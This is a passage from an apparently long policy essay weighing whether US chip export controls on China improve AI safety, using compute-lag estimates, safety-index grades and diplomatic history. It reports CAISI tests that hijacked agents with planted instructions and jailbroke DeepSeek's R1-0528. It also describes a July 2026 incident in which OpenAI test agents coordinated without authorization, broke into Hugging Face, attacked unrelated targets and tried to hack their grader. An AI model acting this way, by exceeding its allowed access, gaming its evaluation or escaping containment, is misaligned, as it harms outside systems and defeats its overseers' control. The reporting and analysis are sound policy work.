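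Tests can also make Chinese models look worse than they are in use. AISI did not tune its setup to the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. In the K3 test, the American models ran without the safeguards they have in normal use. AISI also estimated that one attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, so an attacker could make about 71 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. Those attempts are no use if they all fail, but they may be worth making if the attacker needs to get in only once.

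A lag of the same number of months now means a larger gap in capability than it used to. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz guessed that K3 was about six months behind and at least four. He called that fewer months than before, "but the months are denser now." On Epoch AI's index, models gained 6 points a year before reasoning models and 14 points a year since, so a seven-month lag has grown from 3.5 points to about 8.

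### From a compute gap to a lag

The lag formula used earlier, with algorithmic progress included, is:

lag in months = 12 × ln(compute ratio) / ln(yearly growth of effective compute)

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* puts the growth of the largest training runs at four to five times a year. With fivefold growth in compute and threefold growth in efficiency, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. Epoch AI's ratio of 7.2 then gives:

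12 × ln(7.2) / ln(15) ≈ 9 months

This is close to the measured lags, but the formula could have produced many other answers. The table shows the lag in months for the compute ratios above and for the 16 to 1 that 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* gives:

| Yearly growth of effective compute | Ratio of 5 | Ratio of 7.2 | Ratio of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5× | 10 | 12 | 17 |
| 15× | 7 | 9 | 12 |
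| 30× | 6 | 7 | 10 |

The top row uses 2.5-fold yearly growth in training runs instead of fivefold. The computing power of AI chips sold grows 2.5-fold a year, and training runs would grow at roughly the same rate if the largest developers could no longer raise their share of the world's chips. The bottom row uses sixfold gains in efficiency instead of threefold.

The formula assumes equal growth, equal skill and no copying. Its most doubtful assumption is that a country's total compute can stand in for the compute used in a single training run. A country's chips are also used to recommend videos and serve cloud customers, and the title of Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) suggests that the companies training the strongest models still use less than half of the world's AI compute. A country with a tenth of the leader's compute could match the leader's largest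 run by putting all of its chips into one project.

Compute varies far more between single training runs than between national totals. Epoch AI estimates, in figures it labels speculative, that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, that Alibaba trained Qwen3-Max, released a month later, with 1.5 × 10²⁵, and that xAI trained Grok 4 with about 5 × 10²⁶. GPT-5 therefore took 4.4 times as much compute as Qwen3-Max, and Grok 4 took 33 times as much. Grok 4 nevertheless scored below GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index. Six and a half months after Grok 4's release, Kimi K2.5 matched its score with about one eighty-sixth of the compute, although the formula would have predicted a lag of 20 months. Something other than compute, whether better methods, distillation or waste at xAI, offset most of Grok 4's compute advantage.

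Even on its own assumptions, the formula implies that the controls only delay China. If the ratio stays at 7.2, China reaches every American level about nine months late. The controls can lengthen that delay only by widening the ratio, and each extra month requires a ratio 25 percent larger. A one-year lag requires a ratio of 15, and a two-year lag requires 225. If enforcement were perfect and China had only Huawei's chips, which amount to under 4 percent of Nvidia's output, the lag would be about 14 months. It would reach 20 months if Huawei's output fell to 1 percent of Nvidia's, which Epoch AI thinks is possible by 2028 without foreign memory.

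### How much of the gap the controls explain

Chinese founders have blamed the controls directly. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that money had never been his company's problem and that the ban on shipping advanced chips was. Founders have an interest in seeing the ban lifted, though, and Tencent's president has told investors that his company has plenty of chips. Companies' actions are better evidence. Companies have paid smugglers, rented servers in Malaysia and flown hard drives there to use them, all of which costs more than buying the chips legally. This shows that the controls hurt these companies, but not how much further ahead they would be without them.

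Chinese developers also have less money. The six leading Chinese AI companies earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs expected five large American technology companies to spend roughly $764 billion on AI infrastructure and related investment in 2026, and four Chinese ones about $102 billion. That ratio of 7.5 is almost the same as the ratio of compute. Taken at face value, this would mean that money explains the whole gap and the controls none of it.

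But Chinese companies can't spend money on chips that nobody will sell them. License records that Congress published in November show that Chinese buyers had requested 3.44 million H200s and MI325Xs by May 2026. At the $25,000 per chip assumed earlier, those would cost $86 billion, most of what the four Chinese companies invest in a year. Some of the requests were surely inflated, because buyers who expect rationing ask for more than they need. The chip shortage also partly explains the low revenue, since Moonshot had to turn away subscribers after K3's launch.

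The requests allow a rough estimate of what the restrictions cost China. Epoch AI's shares of the world's 20 million H100e give the United States 14.4 million and China 2 million. The table adds the chips that buyers wanted, counting each as one H100e and keeping growth at 15-fold:

| Case | Compute ratio | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Present stock | 7.2 | 8.7 |
| The 880,000 approved chips arrive | 5.0 | 7.1 |
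| All 3.44 million requested chips arrive | 2.6 | 4.3 |

Washington had approved the 880,000 chips, so most of the 1.6-month difference between the first two cases is due to Beijing, which let few of them into the mainland. American licensing decisions account for the next 2.8 months. The last 4.3 months of the gap would remain even if both governments had let every chip through.

Each of these numbers could be well off. The American stock would have kept growing while the chips arrived, which would make both reductions smaller. The requests leave out Blackwells and the chips that China would have bought between 2022 and 2025 without the controls, and including them would make the reductions larger. The estimate also ignores copying, which lets a developer catch up without the chips. American controls plausibly explain a few months of the lag, but probably not most of it.

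The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has published an estimate that gives the controls a larger role. According to Heffernan, it calculated that an American advantage of about 16 to 1 in training compute should produce a 13-month lead. The measured lead is about 6.5 months. The institute attributes the whole difference to distillation, although smuggled chips, rented chips and better Chinese methods would have the same effect. The size of the difference also depends on the ratio of 16 to 1. With Epoch AI's ratio of 7.2 to 1, the predicted lead is about nine months, which leaves only two or three months to attribute to distillation.

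### The argument over Kimi K3

Skeptics of the controls point to Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026. On release, it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's front-end coding tests, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that on Moonshot's own list of 35 benchmarks, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute titled his report "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

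The skeptics' better evidence is that the lag is shrinking. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months on hacking tasks for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, and 4 to 7 months for those released in 2026. If the controls were working as intended, the lag should have grown as the Chinese stock of legal chips aged. Its decline is hard to explain unless Chinese developers found ways around the shortage.

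Supporters of the controls can argue that K3 is less surprising than it looked. *On Kimi K3* reports that the model's preliminary, unofficial score on Epoch AI's index falls exactly on the trend line of earlier Chinese models. It also warns that K3 probably does better on benchmarks than in practice and used more tokens than its rivals to reach that score. AISI's comparison ended too early to show whether open-weight models could match the jump in hacking ability that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026, and K3 did not match it. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers, argues that China keeps up only with American help. Signs of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in the weights of K3 and DeepSeek's V4 support that view.

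The skeptics are right that US export controls, as enforced so far, have not widened China's lag in AI, but the Blackwell evidence does not show what stricter enforcement would do.

The first signs of a widening gap are ambiguous. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported on 27 November that the gap could grow from three to six months to about nine, and that Z.ai had delayed a release. The remote-access rule was then eight days old, too new to have delayed a nearly finished model. Ahmed also names China's immature chips and the American crackdown on distillation as causes. Because the remote-access rule and the crackdown came within months of each other, a longer lag in 2027 would not by itself show which of them caused it.

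## Whether the states denied chips are the less careful ones

US controls have probably added a few months to China's lag. Whether those months make anyone safer depends on premise 4, that the states denied chips are less careful than the states supplied with them and that the benefits of the delay outweigh its drawbacks.

### How a country gets on the embargo list

The State Department decides which countries fall under a US arms embargo and publishes its decisions in the Federal Register, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026). The government generally refuses to license weapons or military equipment and services for those countries. BIS uses the same list for AI chips because the chips can help armed forces. The November 2026 rule covers companies from 22 countries.

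How a country tests its AI systems was not a criterion for denying it chips. Most of the denied countries, such as Cuba and Belarus, have no developer near the frontier, so denying them chips has little effect on who builds the strongest agents. In practice, premise 4, that the denied states are the less careful ones, is mostly a claim about China.

### Grading the developers

Outsiders can check some kinds of care. A developer can test its models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, before release. It can publish a safety framework that says which test results would make it add protections or stop. It can also guard its weights against theft, limit what its agents can do, and report serious incidents. The law may require some of these steps.

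The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute is a US nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, with an A worth 4 points and an F worth 0. The table shows overall scores from the 2026 index and the earlier *AI Safety Index* (2025), along with the 2026 grades in three areas. "Testing" covers tests for dangerous abilities and access for outside testers. "Harms" includes how models do on safety benchmarks.

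| Developer | Country | Score, December 2025 | Score, July 2026 | Testing | Frameworks | Harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | US | 2.31 | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | US | 2.08 | 2.01 | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | US | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ | C- | D- |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | China | 1.12 | 0.88 | F | D- | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.98 | 0.87 | F | D- | C- |
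| xAI | US | 1.17 | 0.65 | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | China | 1.02 | 0.47 | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | France | – | 0.33 | F | F | F |

The American companies average 1.78 and the Chinese ones 0.74. Of the 15 possible pairs of one American and one Chinese company in the table, the American company scored higher in 13. In the other two, xAI scored lower than the Chinese company. Adding Mistral, which can also buy the chips, makes it 13 of 18, because Mistral scored lower than every Chinese company. Premise 4 therefore holds on average but has clear exceptions.

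The gap between the American and Chinese averages grew from 0.83 to 1.04 points in seven months. The institute added two indicators and a new reviewer during that time, which may explain part of the increase.

None of the three Chinese companies has published a safety framework, and all three failed on testing. They did better on harms, where Z.ai and Alibaba beat Meta, xAI and Mistral. The harms assessment depends more on how models behave and less on what companies publish, so some of the Chinese companies' shortfall may be a lack of disclosure. The institute concedes that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer its survey, but neither did xAI or Mistral.

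The published frameworks are also weaker than the grades might suggest. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) notes that nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set thresholds at which a model requires extra caution, but they share no benchmark. The institute's reviewers found that the frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to decide. No company scored above a D+ on preparation for losing control of AI.

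The index omits Moonshot AI and MiniMax, whose models show signs of having been trained on restricted Blackwell chips. It also can't compare how well companies protect their weights, because they rarely disclose that. Such protection is mostly irrelevant for open-weight models, because the developer has already published the weights and can't withdraw them after finding a dangerous ability. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, which is a difference in care between the two groups, though Mistral and some American developers publish weights too.

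### Government tests and legal duties

In September 2025, CAISI, the US government's testing office, examined how easily people could misuse DeepSeek's models. It tested agents by planting malicious instructions in the material they read, a technique called hijacking. Agents built on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow the planted instructions than agents built on the leading American models. When testers used a common method of getting around safeguards, R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

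CAISI is not neutral, because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also enforces the export controls. R1-0528 is old, and DeepSeek has since released much stronger models. But a gap that large is hard to attribute to bias, and the Chinese model tested most recently, Kimi K3, still attempted simulated attacks despite its safeguards.

Chinese law gives the state more power over developers than American law does. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to assess its security and register their algorithms if the service could influence public opinion. The rules deal mainly with content that the state considers harmful. A second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, lists loss of control among the risks of AI, but the framework is voluntary. The Future of Life Institute attributes Z.ai's and Alibaba's grades largely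 to Chinese regulation rather than to the companies' own leadership on safety. The institute calls leaving extreme risks entirely to the government "complete passivity".

Congress has passed no general law on the safety of frontier models. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and New York and Illinois have passed their own laws. American law therefore pushes developers toward disclosure, while Chinese law gives officials a say before release. Neither country requires developers to show that their agents will stay under control.

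Some supporters of the controls care less about testing than about which governments the developers answer to. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* argues that democracies must lead in AI so that they, not authoritarian governments, shape its rules and norms. On this view, a Chinese company with excellent safety tests would still be a problem, because the Communist Party could direct how it used its models. This is a coherent reason for denying China chips, but it doesn't show that American developers build agents more safely.

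Being in a state with access to advanced chips doesn't guarantee that a company will restrict how its models are used. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models and later reversed those bans. Its reviewers criticized Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab, Iran. American officials allege that leading Chinese AI companies have military ties, which Alibaba and Z.ai deny.

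### Agents that attacked outside systems

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the model-hosting company. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents took part, coordinating through a message board that nobody had authorized. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that was grading them. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, but the company did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

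Amodei runs Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, but he admits that less severe incidents have happened there and at other companies. He asks every frontier company to act as if the July break-in had been its own. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over enough of the internet to cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

The index collected its evidence up to 3 June, so OpenAI's grade does not reflect the break-in. No comparable case at a Chinese company is publicly known. Chinese agents may be too weak to do the same, Chinese companies may run too few of them, or the companies may not disclose such incidents. If the number of agents matters, the chip shortage has made such accidents less likely in China, which counts in favor of the controls. But the controls also concentrate the world's most capable agents in American companies, and the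 worst known accident happened at one of them.

One could read the July incident as evidence for premise 4, because OpenAI let outsiders investigate and published the results. A company that hides its failures is more dangerous than one that reports them. But the reports describe agents that had already escaped the limits meant to contain them.

### Russia, Iran, North Korea and the Gulf

The index covers companies with the most capable models, and none of them is from Russia, Iran or North Korea. There is almost no public evidence about how those states test AI agents, so a claim that they are less careful has to rest on how they behave in other fields. The clearest case is North Korea, whose hackers the FBI blamed for stealing about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. A government that steals on that scale would presumably use AI agents to hack outside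 targets deliberately.

Chip controls explain only part of why these three states lack frontier models. Any of them could pay for a modest program like the illustrative one, but Iran or North Korea would struggle to match OpenAI's spending on research compute. Training also takes experienced engineers who have better-paid options elsewhere. The controls do little to stop one of these governments from running a downloaded open-weight model, which is the more likely danger.

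The Gulf states are a better test of whether Washington supplies chips based on how careful the recipient is. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia to each buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 GB300s. At about 2.5 H100e per chip, each allowance is nearly 90,000 H100e, slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's whole data center at Horinger. The department attached security and reporting requirements, and has since made exports to the Emirates easier.

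Security conditions can keep chips from reaching China, but they don't measure how carefully the buyer would train an agent, and no Gulf developer is in the index. Since both countries are monarchies, the argument that democracies should lead doesn't explain the licenses. Washington seems to trust these governments as partners and expects them to keep the chips where they are. That may be a sound basis for trade policy, but it is a different test from the one in premise 4.

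### What a lead buys

Amodei makes the strongest recent argument that delay is useful. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling agents, but that current models can. He believes an extra year or two spent on making models do what people intend could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure. He would keep the chip controls because he does not want a slowdown to let Beijing overtake the United States, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

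A lead of about seven months is shorter than the time he wants. If American developers slow down while China keeps its pace, every month of delay costs a month of lead. Suppose they train with half the compute they would otherwise use. With effective compute growing 15-fold a year, the lag formula gives a cost of:

12 × ln(2) / ln(15) ≈ 3 months

Cutting compute to a quarter would delay American developers by about six months. They could therefore tolerate one large cut, but they could not gain a year or two this way unless China slowed as well.

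ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that if the US slowed down, China would slow somewhat too, even without an agreement. It compares Chinese developers to a cyclist riding in the leader's slipstream, because they copy American models and can buy training tasks for much less once the tasks are a few months old. It estimates that China would be 13 or 14 months behind without this help. If the help is worth about six months, and American companies held each new model back for six more months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of fresh models to learn from, and the balance might barely change.

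That result depends on how much China gains from following. On Epoch AI's smaller estimate of the American compute advantage, following gains China only two or three months, and holding back American releases for six months would let Chinese public models close much of the gap. American companies would keep their private lead because they would still be building models. But holding back releases does nothing to prevent accidents inside a company, such as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test.

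Chip controls still have a role in this argument, because the less compute China has of its own, the more it depends on American progress and the more an American slowdown would slow China too.

It is less clear that American companies would use their lead to be careful. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous limits, and that some made the pledges depend on what competitors do. Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of a slowdown or pause, but only if several companies in several countries, including China, stopped together under terms everyone could verify.

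Chip controls can't stop American companies from racing each other, because they give the United States a lead over China without giving any American company a lead over its American rivals. OpenAI has the same reason to hurry ahead of Anthropic whether DeepSeek is three months or thirty months behind. The United States can turn its lead into caution only with rules that bind all the American companies. Amodei admits that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support.

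In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, who are outside inspectors with access similar to an employee's. He proposed a law that would also limit how far companies can let AI build its successors. The White House has encouraged similar inspections across the industry. But President Trump opposes slowing down and says "whoever wins AI wins", according to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026).

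### Whether the controls sharpen the race

Critics argue that treating AI as a contest with China makes American developers less careful. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* describes how the House of Representatives voted in May 2025 for a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, with supporters warning that the United States would otherwise lose to China. The ban never became law. This is good evidence that fear of China weakens safety rules, but weaker evidence against chip controls, since politicians would fear China even without them. A government confident in its lead might even find it easier to regulate.

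The effect on China is harder to predict. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but calls Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. China might respond with the sabotage that *Superintelligence Strategy* predicts between rival powers. Bauschard also asks why anyone should assume that Washington would still control AI powerful enough to decide such a contest.

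So far China has mostly responded by making itself less dependent on foreign suppliers. The Internet Governance Project reports that since December 2025 China has required new chip factories to buy at least half of their equipment from domestic suppliers. That would make any future agreement to limit training harder to check. The project also cites Federal Reserve economists who estimated that export controls since 2010 reduced the value of affected American companies by $158 billion and that of the Chinese targets by $18 billion. These figures cover many kinds of controls and don't measure safety, but the losses are part of the cost of any delay the controls cause.

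The controls have clearly lost the United States some goodwill. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay proof of American "technological hegemony". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei accepts that a slowdown will need China's cooperation but asks Washington to restrict China's chips and widen the American lead. Xiao Qian, a researcher at Tsinghua University, pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-weight models.

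*Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci's letter to The Straits Times, raises a similar worry from outside China. Falcucci thinks the case for the controls may be sound, but that opening a proposed partnership with them gives up political room to gain material leverage. He suggests starting from what both countries stand to lose. He cites a study that found that describing a rival negatively makes the public less willing to cooperate against shared threats, though he notes that it did not cover political leaders.

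### The September dialogue and chips as a bargaining tool

The United States and China trusted each other enough to agree in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should make decisions about nuclear weapons. The Korea Times describes later talks between the US Treasury and Chinese economic planners about financial stability and misuse of AI by criminals and other hostile groups.

On 25 September 2026, after Trump hosted Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios. China's statement called the dialogue the China-U.S. AI Dialogue, and Amodei welcomed the incident channel. The two countries set up the channel while the chip controls were in force and eleven days after the report on the commerce ministry's rebuke, so the controls do not rule out cooperation. But the channel requires far less of either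 government than a deal to slow training, under which each would have to let the other check its data centers. Beijing also has a new grievance, the November remote-access rule.

It is somewhat reassuring that the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on nuclear missiles in the 1970s while a Western committee was still coordinating restrictions on technology exports to the Soviet bloc. However, those two countries could count many of each other's missiles by satellite, and a satellite can't show what an AI chip is computing.

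In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will never accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should threaten to throttle China's AI with export controls unless both countries slow down. The United States would gain leverage by being willing to ease the pressure in return. Amodei, by contrast, wants to coordinate with China "while also holding the line on export controls", which gives China less reason to agree. Xiang's objection is therefore stronger against Amodei's plan than against Salib's.

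Chatham House doubts that chips are worth much as a bargaining tool, because better algorithms and smuggling already weaken the controls. It would rather have the United States and its allies limit large training runs, check who uses powerful models through the cloud, and restrict what those users can ask for. Evading all of these measures would be harder than evading one. But most of them apply only to companies and data centers that cooperating governments control, so they wouldn't cover Chinese developers training at home unless Beijing joined.

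Washington has also weakened its bargaining position by licensing the H200 for China without asking for any commitment on how Chinese companies test or control their agents. Beijing has been reluctant to let the chips in, which suggests that it would not concede much to get more of them. It might concede more for Blackwells, which Chinese developers have gone to great trouble to get. An offer of Blackwells will become less attractive as Huawei's chips improve, so a government that wants to trade the controls for a safety agreement has a few years to do it.
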